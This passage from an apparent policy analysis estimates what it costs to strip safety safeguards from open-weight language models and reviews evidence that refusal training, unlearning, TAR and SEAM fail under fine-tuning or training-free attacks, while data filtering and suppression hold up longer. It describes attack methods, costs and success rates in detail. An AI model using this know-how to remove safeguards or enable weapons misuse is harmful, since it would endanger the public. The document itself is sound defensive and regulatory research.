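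The attack by O'Brien and colleagues provides most of the figures for a conversion. A standard approximation puts the operations needed for training at 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. For each weight and token, about two operations go on making a prediction and four on working out how to adjust the weights. A model with 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens of text therefore needs

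> 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Real training takes more operations than this. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models, the computers performed about 8.32 operations per weight and token, mainly because they discarded intermediate results to save memory and then recalculated them. That raises the total to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each of their Nvidia H100 chips performed 558 trillion operations a second, 56 per cent of the manufacturer's stated maximum. At that speed, one chip would finish the attack in about 8.6 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the attack would cost about $26.

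This agrees with the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues estimated. The minutes they mention are also possible, but not on one chip with examples this long. The same work would take about four minutes, and cost the same, if it were split perfectly across 128 chips. An attack with shorter examples could be quick even on one chip. Three thousand steps, each with 16 examples of 200 tokens, come to under 10 million tokens, which would take about a quarter of an hour at the speed above.

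Other estimates for the full 10,000 steps are nearer $200, mostly because of differences in efficiency and rental price. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which have roughly the same arithmetic speed as H100s and more memory. That is 34 chip-hours, about four times the 8.6 in the calculation. Small batches and less carefully tuned software probably explain much of the gap. Renting the chips for 34 chip-hours costs about $100 at $3 an hour and about $200 at $6. Both estimates are reasonable, and neither includes wages, data or failed attempts.

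### A larger model and a longer search

If the model had 690 billion weights, a hundred times as many, and used all of them for every token, the operations and the cost for the same text would also be a hundred times as large. It would take 1.2 × 10²¹ operations by the standard approximation and cost about $2,600 at the higher efficiency.

An attacker also has to find settings that work. *TamperBench* gives its simulated attacker 40 trials for most combinations of model and attack, each with a different learning rate, length or other setting. Henderson and colleagues allowed 50. Forty full runs take 40 times as much compute as one.

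| Attack with 300 million tokens, at $3 per chip-hour | Cost at the efficiency of the original training | Cost at the efficiency of the actual attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion weights, one run | $26 | $100 |
| 6.9 billion weights, 40 runs | $1,000 | $4,100 |
| 690 billion weights, one run | $2,600 | $10,000 |
| 690 billion weights, 40 runs | $100,000 | $410,000 |

The figures for 40 runs are probably too high, because a sensible attacker would abandon bad settings early. Forty trials of 500 steps followed by one run of 10,000 equal three full runs, which would cost about $80 to $300 for the smaller model. The setting that looks best after 500 steps may not be best after 10,000, though.

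*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker should expect to spend before finding a jailbreak prompt that works across a whole category of harmful requests. The estimate is lower when working prompts are common and higher when it costs more to confirm that a prompt is reliable. The method also distinguishes an attacker who screens prompts cheaply from one who fully tests them all. It would suit tampering too. If a full tampering run costs $100 and one setting in forty works, an attacker who tries settings at random should expect to spend $4,000, and one who screens them first would spend much less.

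The figures for the larger model depend on its design. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. A model with a trillion weights that used 32 billion per token would in principle need less than five times the computation of the 6.9-billion-weight model, or about $120 a run at the higher efficiency. A model's total number of weights can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of attacking it.

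Memory is a harder obstacle to overcome. Full fine-tuning with a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, so the 690-billion-weight model would need about 11 terabytes of memory, or about 140 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The attacker would need the chips for only about six hours, but would have to find someone willing to rent out that many at once and know how to make them work together. Training an adapter avoids most of the extra memory and about a third of the operations, but the chips must still hold the original weights.

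The conversion also shows that a fixed budget would test larger models less thoroughly, even though they are more likely to be dangerous. The invented rule allowed $50,000 of computing and up to 100 million tokens per attack. That would pay for between 1,500 and 5,800 full-length attacks on the 6.9-billion-weight model, but only 15 to 58 on the 690-billion-weight model, which might not cover even one search of 40 settings.

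## How large a budget should a safeguard have to survive, and for how long?

A regulator can work out an attack budget by deciding whom it wants to stop and estimating what they could spend on tampering. It then has to raise that figure, because published weights stay available while tampering gets cheaper.

### Choosing the attacker

Developers' own policies are of limited help. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve frontier developers as of April 2026. Some used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Magic's policy was unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing of the kind.

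Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The money scale has five tiers, with boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. These boundaries are based partly on records of what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost $50,000 or less in 2026 dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

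These sums covered whole operations, so only part of a similar budget would be available for tampering with a model. But the cheap plots are a poor guide to the harms that a tamper-resistance rule is meant to prevent. Aum Shinrikyo's programme is a much closer match, and it cost more than a thousand times the upper limit for a typical European plot.

RAND, an American research organisation, built a simpler scale for its 2024 report on protecting weights from theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It combines money, people, time and infrastructure into five categories of operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions. The lowest category is one person with limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The second is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third is ten experienced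 professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The European code of practice calls for companies to defend their weights against almost exactly this third group. The top two categories are state operations with budgets of up to $10 million and up to $1 billion.

A regulator's most important choice is between a budget of $10,000 and one of $1 million. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations and well-known criminal hacking groups in the $1 million category, so a rule with a $10,000 budget would not cover them. But RAND's categories describe people who break into computer networks, so a regulator would have to replace hacking skill with the ability to train models.

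RAND also warns that its ratings estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If fifty groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a safeguard, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If a successful group then shares its modified model, others can use it without breaking the safeguard themselves.

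RAND also warns that attackers who already own what they need can mount one more attack for far less than it would cost to build the capability from nothing. A company with its own chips and fine-tuning software might spend almost nothing extra on tampering, while an outsider would have to pay for both.

### When AI supplies the skill

One of Zhang's example attackers is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, has training in microbiology, and can spend several months but less than $1,000. This person is two levels below the minimum for changing a model's weights on Zhang's skill scale. They could afford a full-length attack on a 7-billion-weight model, which costs roughly $100 to $200 in computing, but would not know how to run it.

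AI agents, which can write and run software with little supervision, may remove that obstacle. Developers are building models to do machine-learning research, which routinely involves preparing data, fixing failed runs and trying new settings. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, gives some idea of what agents cost. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. If an agent could prepare a tampering attack with a similar number of tokens, it would save most of the $1,600 in wages assumed in the previous section.

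That test measured hacking rather than fine-tuning, so its results are only suggestive here. Still, a regulator shouldn't count on scarce skills to protect a file that will be available for years. It is safer to assume that every attacker will eventually have a competent engineer, leaving money and perhaps data as the barriers.

### Allowing for falling costs

Suppose that breaking a safeguard costs *C* today and that the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it will cost *C*/*r*ᵗ. For the safeguard to remain beyond the reach of an attacker with budget *B*, that figure must be at least *B*, so

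> *C* ≥ *B* × *r*ᵗ.

The result depends heavily on *r*. A low estimate is 1.4, which counts only the yearly increase in computation per dollar from better hardware. A higher estimate, about 4.2, also counts better algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, which is multiplied by the 1.4 from hardware to give 4.2.

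For an attacker with $10,000 and a period of three years, the low rate gives $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000. The high rate gives $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000. The same calculation for RAND's five categories gives the following figures.

| Operation, as RAND defines it | Budget | Breaking cost needed today for three years, at 1.4 a year | At 4.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | $2,700 | $74,000 |
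| One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | $27,000 | $740,000 |
| Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | $2.7 million | $74 million |
| 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | $27 million | $740 million |
| 1,000 leading specialists, years | $1 billion | $2.7 billion | $74 billion |

How long a safeguard must last matters as much as the choice of attacker. At the high rate, a safeguard must cost $42,000 to break to protect against the $10,000 attacker for one year, and about $13 million to protect for five years.

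The formula can also show how long a test result holds. The invented rule in the first section allowed $50,000 of computing. A safeguard that only just survived that attack would withstand an attacker with $10,000 for 4.8 years at the low rate, but for only about 13 months at the high rate. A certificate should therefore have an expiry date, although the published weights will remain available after it.

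### Which rate applies to tampering?

The threefold gain from algorithms probably doesn't carry over fully to tampering. It applies to training a new model, where a developer can change the design, the data and the training method. Someone attacking a published model has to work with its existing design. Better training methods and better-chosen data would still help, so the right rate may lie between 1.4 and 4.2 in an ordinary year.

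However, attacks may not improve at a steady rate. A researcher could publish a method that suddenly cuts the cost a hundredfold, and no reasonable value of *r* allows for that. The formula also assumes that every part of the cost falls at the same rate. Cheaper chips don't make wages, specialist data or laboratory documents cheaper, although AI agents could reduce spending on wages.

The starting cost is uncertain too. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built resisted fine-tuning that cost up to about $200 in computing. If we take $200 as the cost of breaking the safeguard, that cost would have to rise about 140-fold to meet the $27,000 target and 3,700-fold to meet the $740,000 one.

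An attacker may need even less than $200. When Rosati and colleagues applied their rescaling to the filtered model, it scored 69.3 per cent on its biology training questions, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9 per cent. It still did worse on new questions, scoring 54 per cent against the unfiltered model's 60. These short runs suggest that some of the original resistance came from how the weights were arranged rather than from missing knowledge.

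### Do larger models cost more to break?

The $200 figure comes from a model of about 7 billion weights, and the models that worry regulators may be a hundred times as large. A simple way to extrapolate is

> *C* = *C*₀ × (*N*/*N*₀)ᵏ,

where *C*₀ is the cost of breaking a model with *N*₀ weights, *N* is the size of the larger model, and *k* describes how cost grows with size. Because computation per token rises with the number of weights in use, *k* is about 1 if a larger model needs the same amount of harmful text as a smaller one. It is below 1 if larger models need less text and above 1 if they need more.

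Two reasons to expect a value below 1 are that larger models usually learn more from each example and that they may be better at working out missing material from related knowledge the developer left in. The table shows how large *k* would have to be to keep the $10,000 attacker out for three years.

| Cost of breaking a 7-billion-weight model today | 70 billion weights, costs falling 1.4 a year | 70 billion, 4.2 a year | 700 billion, 1.4 a year | 700 billion, 4.2 a year |
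|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Starting from $200, *k* has to exceed 1 in every column. Greater size would not be enough unless larger models also took more text to break.

Until recently there was little evidence about *k*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, out of the training data. The largest filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation, and this gap grew with model size.

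That measures how much the model lacks at release, not how hard it is to restore what is missing. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their original training computation to catch up, but they did not necessarily need less computation in total. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so the original computation grew with the square of the size. A falling share is therefore compatible with any *k* below 2.

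Glarou and Jaggi (2026) provide figures for estimating *k* in *DETER*. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on text from which the most medical documents had been removed. For some models they also used suppression, in which every 50 ordinary training steps were followed by one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

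With filtering alone, the number of tokens fell slightly as the models grew, from 130,000 to 100,000. With suppression, it rose from 390,000 to 2.09 million. Multiplying tokens by model size gives a *k* of about 0.9 for filtering and 1.8 for suppression. Suppression is therefore the first of these methods to show the kind of growth required in the table, at least for the largest models.

The estimate of 1.8 is fragile because it depends on only four model sizes, and Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting for the largest. Calculated between neighbouring sizes, *k* ranges from about 1.3 to 2.4. Neither study tested truly hazardous knowledge or a model above 2 billion weights.

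The starting cost was also tiny. Fine-tuning the largest suppressed model on 2.09 million tokens would cost about two cents at the higher efficiency and rental price used in the previous section. If *k* stayed at 1.8, the equivalent attack would cost around $35 at 70 billion weights and $2,000 at 700 billion. A trend extended that far is unreliable, but even these favourable estimates fall well short of $27,000.

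### Two limits on useful durability

Making a safeguard harder to break stops being useful once breaking it costs more than training an equivalent model, because an attacker could then train a new model instead. The full rate of 4.2 per year applies here, since someone training a new model can use every improvement in design and method. A model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 to match in three years and less than $10,000 in just under five. With hardware improvements alone, reaching $10,000 would take about 20 years.

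The real limit may be lower, since an attacker doesn't need to reproduce the model's knowledge of poetry or tax law. Someone who wants help with biology could train a narrower model, or start from an unprotected general one and add the missing material. Present safeguards are far below this limit. Breaking Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model took 0.01 per cent as many tokens as its original training.

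A safeguard also loses most of its value when somebody releases a comparable model without one, which could happen much sooner. AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On longer simulated attacks against computer networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

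These results cover only cybersecurity, and AISI relied less on the longer attacks because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar range of four to eight months, based on outside data.

The lag may not keep shrinking. AISI's comparison did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop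 attacks, so attackers could turn to it if another developer's model had a durable safeguard, which would make that safeguard less useful.

If a developer released a model as capable as the best closed ones, the lag between closed and open-weight models would roughly estimate how long its safeguard could matter. A developer whose model only matched existing open-weight models might gain no time. For a six-month period, the formula requires that the safeguard cost only $12,000 to $20,000 to break in order to keep out an attacker with a $10,000 budget. Requiring three years of protection makes sense only if the rule also binds the developers who would otherwise release an unprotected equivalent, or if those developers are unusually slow to catch up.

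### What a modest barrier could still do

A safeguard that costs a few thousand dollars to break could still stop people who have little money, act on impulse or give up when something doesn't work. Zhang cites records of American terrorism cases in which about one in five attackers planned for ten days or less. But the safeguard protects against these people only until someone better equipped publishes a modified copy of the model. It would do little to deter a group that can already pay for a laboratory and weapon materials.

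A better argument for a modest barrier is that it buys time. Making a safeguard ten times as expensive to break delays when a given attacker can afford to break it by about 19 months at the high rate of decline, or nearly seven years at the low one, unless an equivalent unprotected model becomes available first. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

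How much that time helps depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. A company that uses a closed model to find a flaw in its software might fix the flaw within weeks, so a six-month delay could prevent attacks. Building vaccine factories or extending the screening of DNA orders to every supplier would take much longer. A regulator that justifies a tamper-resistance rule as a way to gain time should therefore say which defences it expects to be ready, and when.

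## How much tampering do today's safeguards survive?

The safeguards tested so far fall well short of the breaking costs in the previous section. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack such defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps. Part of the gap comes from the different units, since 5,000 examples make only about 310 steps at 16 examples per step. Ordinary safety training and unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something it has learned, can fail within dozens of steps.

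Most of these safeguards leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights and are meant to stop the model from using it. The ones that have lasted longest keep the model from learning it.

### Refusal training

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that harmful fine-tuning therefore often removes refusals rather than teaching the model anything new. Removing refusals takes far less data than teaching new knowledge.

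*TamperBench* tested how well refusals withstand nine attacks in 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Some were base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B with an added defence. Two of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless text, as a well-meaning company might. Six trained it on harmful examples in different ways, and one altered its internal activity without changing the weights.

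For each pair of model and attack, software ran 40 search trials to find the settings that produced the most harmful model. It rejected any result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, by more than 10 per cent of the original. An automatic grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

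Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models of 7 to 8 billion weights without an added defence reached between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores are average grades, so 0.74 doesn't mean the model answered 74 per cent of the requests. Some models also had little protection to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so its final score of 0.90 is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that had refused nearly everything.

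Standard methods worked almost as well as the most effective attack, a kind of harmful fine-tuning that borrows from jailbreaks. That attack averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning and 0.81 for adapter training. Even fine-tuning on harmless text made models more willing to help with harmful requests, though the effect was much smaller.

Larger models were no harder to break. In a smaller trial with 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. If an attacker needs the same number of examples at every size, removing refusals from a larger model takes more computation only because each example does. In the terms of the previous section, *k* is about 1, which is too low for size alone to make an easily removed safeguard hard to remove.

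Some of the differences between models had little to do with refusal. After tampering, Llama models trained as assistants tended to score higher than the base versions, most clearly at the smallest size, because they gave better answers while refusing about as often. A grade that combines willingness with quality can therefore make a more competent model look less protected even when it refuses just as often. In the Qwen3 family, the assistant versions scored somewhat lower than the base versions.

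*TamperBench* mainly tests models trained to refuse harmful requests. Its software could also test models that never learned the hazardous material, but the published experiments did not include any. The grader gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, so a model trained on filtered data might score high for confident instructions that wouldn't work. The result of 0.74 or more for every model is therefore strong evidence against relying on refusals to protect released weights, but much weaker evidence about data filtering.

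### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that already has it, or to make that knowledge inaccessible. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on ordinary text close to what it was. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity on harmful material no longer resembles the original.

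Both can work well until someone fine-tunes the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Llama 3 8B and tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. RMU reduced the model's score on the biosecurity questions from 70.5 to 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks raised the score to an average of 64.9 per cent, reversing about 86 per cent of the reduction.

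Tamirisa and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had a reason to make RMU look weak. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Tse and colleagues cite researchers who broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten *unrelated* examples.

O'Brien and colleagues found something similar when they took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to imitate harmless adaptation. The protection quickly stopped working. General articles could hardly have taught specialist biology, so the models must still have had that knowledge. The researchers' filtered models did not improve on the biology questions after the same training.

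Unlearning a task can make it harder to learn again than if the model had never learned it, at least in a very small model. Rosati and colleagues taught a model a classification task, made it unlearn the task, and then counted the steps it took to recover. It needed about 250 on average, while a version that had never learned the task needed about 75. However, the rescaling described earlier removed most of this obstacle.

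### TAR and other defences that anticipate the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in place of ordinary unlearning. It rehearses attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they work less well. TAR starts with a model that already has some safeguard, which can be a weak one, and then runs two loops:

- **Inner loop:** the computer copies the current model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning.
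- **Outer loop:** it measures how well the attack worked, then changes the *original* weights so that the same attack would work less well. It also corrects for any loss of ordinary ability.

For the weapons-related subjects, the outer loop ran 750 times, drawing its simulated attacks from several sets of data. If *w* is the original set of weights and *a*(*w*) is the model after attack *a*, TAR looks for weights that minimise

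> *λ*₁ × average of *T*(*a*(*w*)) + *λ*₂ × *R*(*w*).

*T*, the resistance penalty, is large when the attacked copy has regained the harmful ability. *R* penalizes the model for getting worse at ordinary text or processing it differently internally. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the weights on *T* and *R*, and for biosecurity they were 4 and 1.

TAR works out the correction for the attacked copy of the model and applies it to the original as though the two were the same. This approximation makes the method feasible for a large model. An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight affects all 64 steps of the simulated attack.

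The choice of *T* mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. The model learned to spoil the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They had more success when they rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible next words, and that version held up through all 64 steps.

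They then tested TAR with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacks lasted 500 steps by default and varied in data, learning rate and method. The table gives scores in per cent, and the post-attack scores are averages across all the attacks.

| WMDP subject | No defence | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
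|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR was clearly better than RMU at keeping the scores down, but it reduced the model's general knowledge score by between 7.5 and 12.6 percentage points. The averages also obscure the most successful attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied when the attacker trained an adapter or used learning rates outside the range simulated during TAR's training. An average of 35.2 per cent would not meet the earlier definition of durability, which requires the safeguard to hold against every attack in the stated class.

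TAR did less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time on average against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against an ordinary refusal-trained one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

The abstract of the TAR paper once said that attackers could not remove the safeguards after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but the current version says hundreds. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR for comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because outside studies, including a re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues, had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

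*TamperBench* adds to those doubts. The published TAR version of Llama 3 8B had a worst-case harmfulness score of about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But its score on MMLU-Pro was only about 18 per cent before any tampering, down from about 45. Eight points of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. A model that has lost this much ability is less useful to everyone, including attackers.

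*TamperBench* also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With four other defences, the scores on the two assistant models stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet their average harmfulness scores after attacks were still at least 0.70.

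Some of these methods were built for a milder threat. When *TamperBench* limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength adapter training, none of the tuned defences in that comparison kept the score below 0.82. Booster might be useful to a company that offers hosted fine-tuning, because the company can inspect customers' data and limit their training, which an open-weight developer cannot do.

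### Attacks that need no training

A defence against fine-tuning may do nothing to stop other kinds of attack. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and a defence called SEAM against two known methods that involve no training. One interferes with how the model represents harmful requests internally, and the other influences how it begins its answer.

SEAM shows why the choice of attack matters. It arranges the weights so that training on harmful examples damages the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. An attack that involves no training doesn't trigger this damage. One such attack raised the share of harmful requests in a test set that a SEAM-protected Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully from 2 to 73 per cent. TAR held up better, with a rise from 5 to 26 per cent. Without either defence, the share rose from 13 to 85 per cent.

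These figures somewhat overstate what a single attempt would achieve, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variations worked, though a much smaller selection was nearly as successful. Their proposed defence, which includes one of these attacks in training, reduced the success rates by 10 to 20 per cent.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, similarly reports that harmful answers from three models increased substantially without any change to the weights. One model had a self-destructing safeguard like SEAM, and another came from safety pretraining, which builds safety into the main training.

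A rule that counted only fine-tuning steps would miss this weakness. Both papers recommend also testing attacks that take little computation, which a laboratory could therefore add easily.

These methods can only bring out information a model already contains. A safeguard that relies on the model lacking that information should therefore resist them better than one that relies on refusal.

### Data filtering

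O'Brien and colleagues built such a safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents related to biological threats before training. They used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous subjects, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. More than 90 per cent of the training documents passed without further checks. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove.

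They also trained a model with a stricter filter that removed every document the word search flagged, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model, and scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. But the stricter filter also removed many harmless biology documents, which could have effects that standard exams don't detect.

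The test used biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. They also used a second format in which the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others.

The researchers attacked each model with four fine-tuning runs of about 10,000 steps on roughly 300 million tokens, two using full fine-tuning and two using adapters. The filtered models resisted throughout, although such an attack costs no more than about $200 in computing, as estimated in the previous sections. The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. The 10,000-step result is not an outside test, because Casper and O'Brien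 led both this study and the review that put the record in outside tests at several hundred steps.

Filtering did less well against an attack on the models' internal activity. This attack raised scores on the multiple-choice questions, but not when the models couldn't compare answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models to guess better rather than uncovering any knowledge of biology.

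#### When the attacker supplies the information

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking complemented each other. But fine-tuning removed that extra protection, so every defence failed against an attacker who combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

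How much this matters depends on how hard the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find it easily, so can the attacker, and the model adds little. But experts usually know better than novices what to search for and how to apply what they find, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks the background knowledge is less useful, when given documents, than one that has it. A regulator who wants to rely on filtering needs that comparison, preferably on long practical tasks rather than exam questions.

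#### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering seems to work for bodies of knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, so a developer can remove most of them. A tendency to insult people or comply with any request doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text.

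Even for knowledge, the limits of filtering aren't clear. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering looks more durable for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within them, and it had little effect when OpenAI applied a version of it to gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another didn't. Filtering is harder still for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

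O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers think text in the style of biology papers may have helped the models guess, even when its content was wrong.

Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the open version of ESM3 was trained without many viral proteins. Earlier work had not tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in biological models. Results from language models may not carry over, because biological models learn from genetic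 or protein sequences rather than written explanations. The paper tests the safeguard by training protein models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering, then measuring how much computation it takes to recover the lost ability through fine-tuning.

#### An outside test of the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues tested the strictly filtered model and concluded that its apparent resistance was an artefact of how its weights were arranged. A simple rescaling made the model learn faster and, after 293 steps, had raised its score on new questions from 45 to 54 per cent, closing most of the gap with the unfiltered model.

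That seriously challenges the 10,000-step figure, but the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. Rosati and colleagues trained directly on exam questions, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers. Questions with answers may teach a model to pass the exam much faster than papers do, while teaching it less biology. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their finding to these runs and this budget. A fair retest would apply the rescaling and then repeat the full attack, using scientific papers as the training data.

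### Suppression during training

Glarou and Jaggi's late-2026 suppression method, described earlier, also did better than unlearning. In their largest model, suppression raised the amount of medical text needed to undo the filtering from about 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million. Adding RMU to the filtered model after training raised that amount only to 150,000.

Before the attack, RMU looked like the stronger safeguard because it lowered the model's performance on medical questions slightly more than suppression did. But suppression took nearly 14 times as much fine-tuning to overcome. A developer who tested the released model without attacking it would have chosen the less tamper-resistant method.

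A further experiment on smaller models supports the same conclusion. Training algorithms keep a running record of recent adjustments, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and suppression. When the two shared a record, suppression seemed far more powerful at the end of training, but nearly all the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of an attack. Sharing a record also did much more damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

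The figure of 2.09 million tokens may understate how much protection remained. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08 per cent of the original training tokens, or about 16 million, and the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one. By then, though, it did no worse than a model trained with Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering, which they had found to be ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading form of unlearning. The gain from suppression over the best filtering may therefore be smaller than the comparison with document filtering suggests.

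Suppression had little effect on general text, but it made the model worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Suppressing a real hazard would probably also make a model worse at the nearest subject, which might be ordinary virology. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and tested it themselves. All their models eventually caught up with the unfiltered version.

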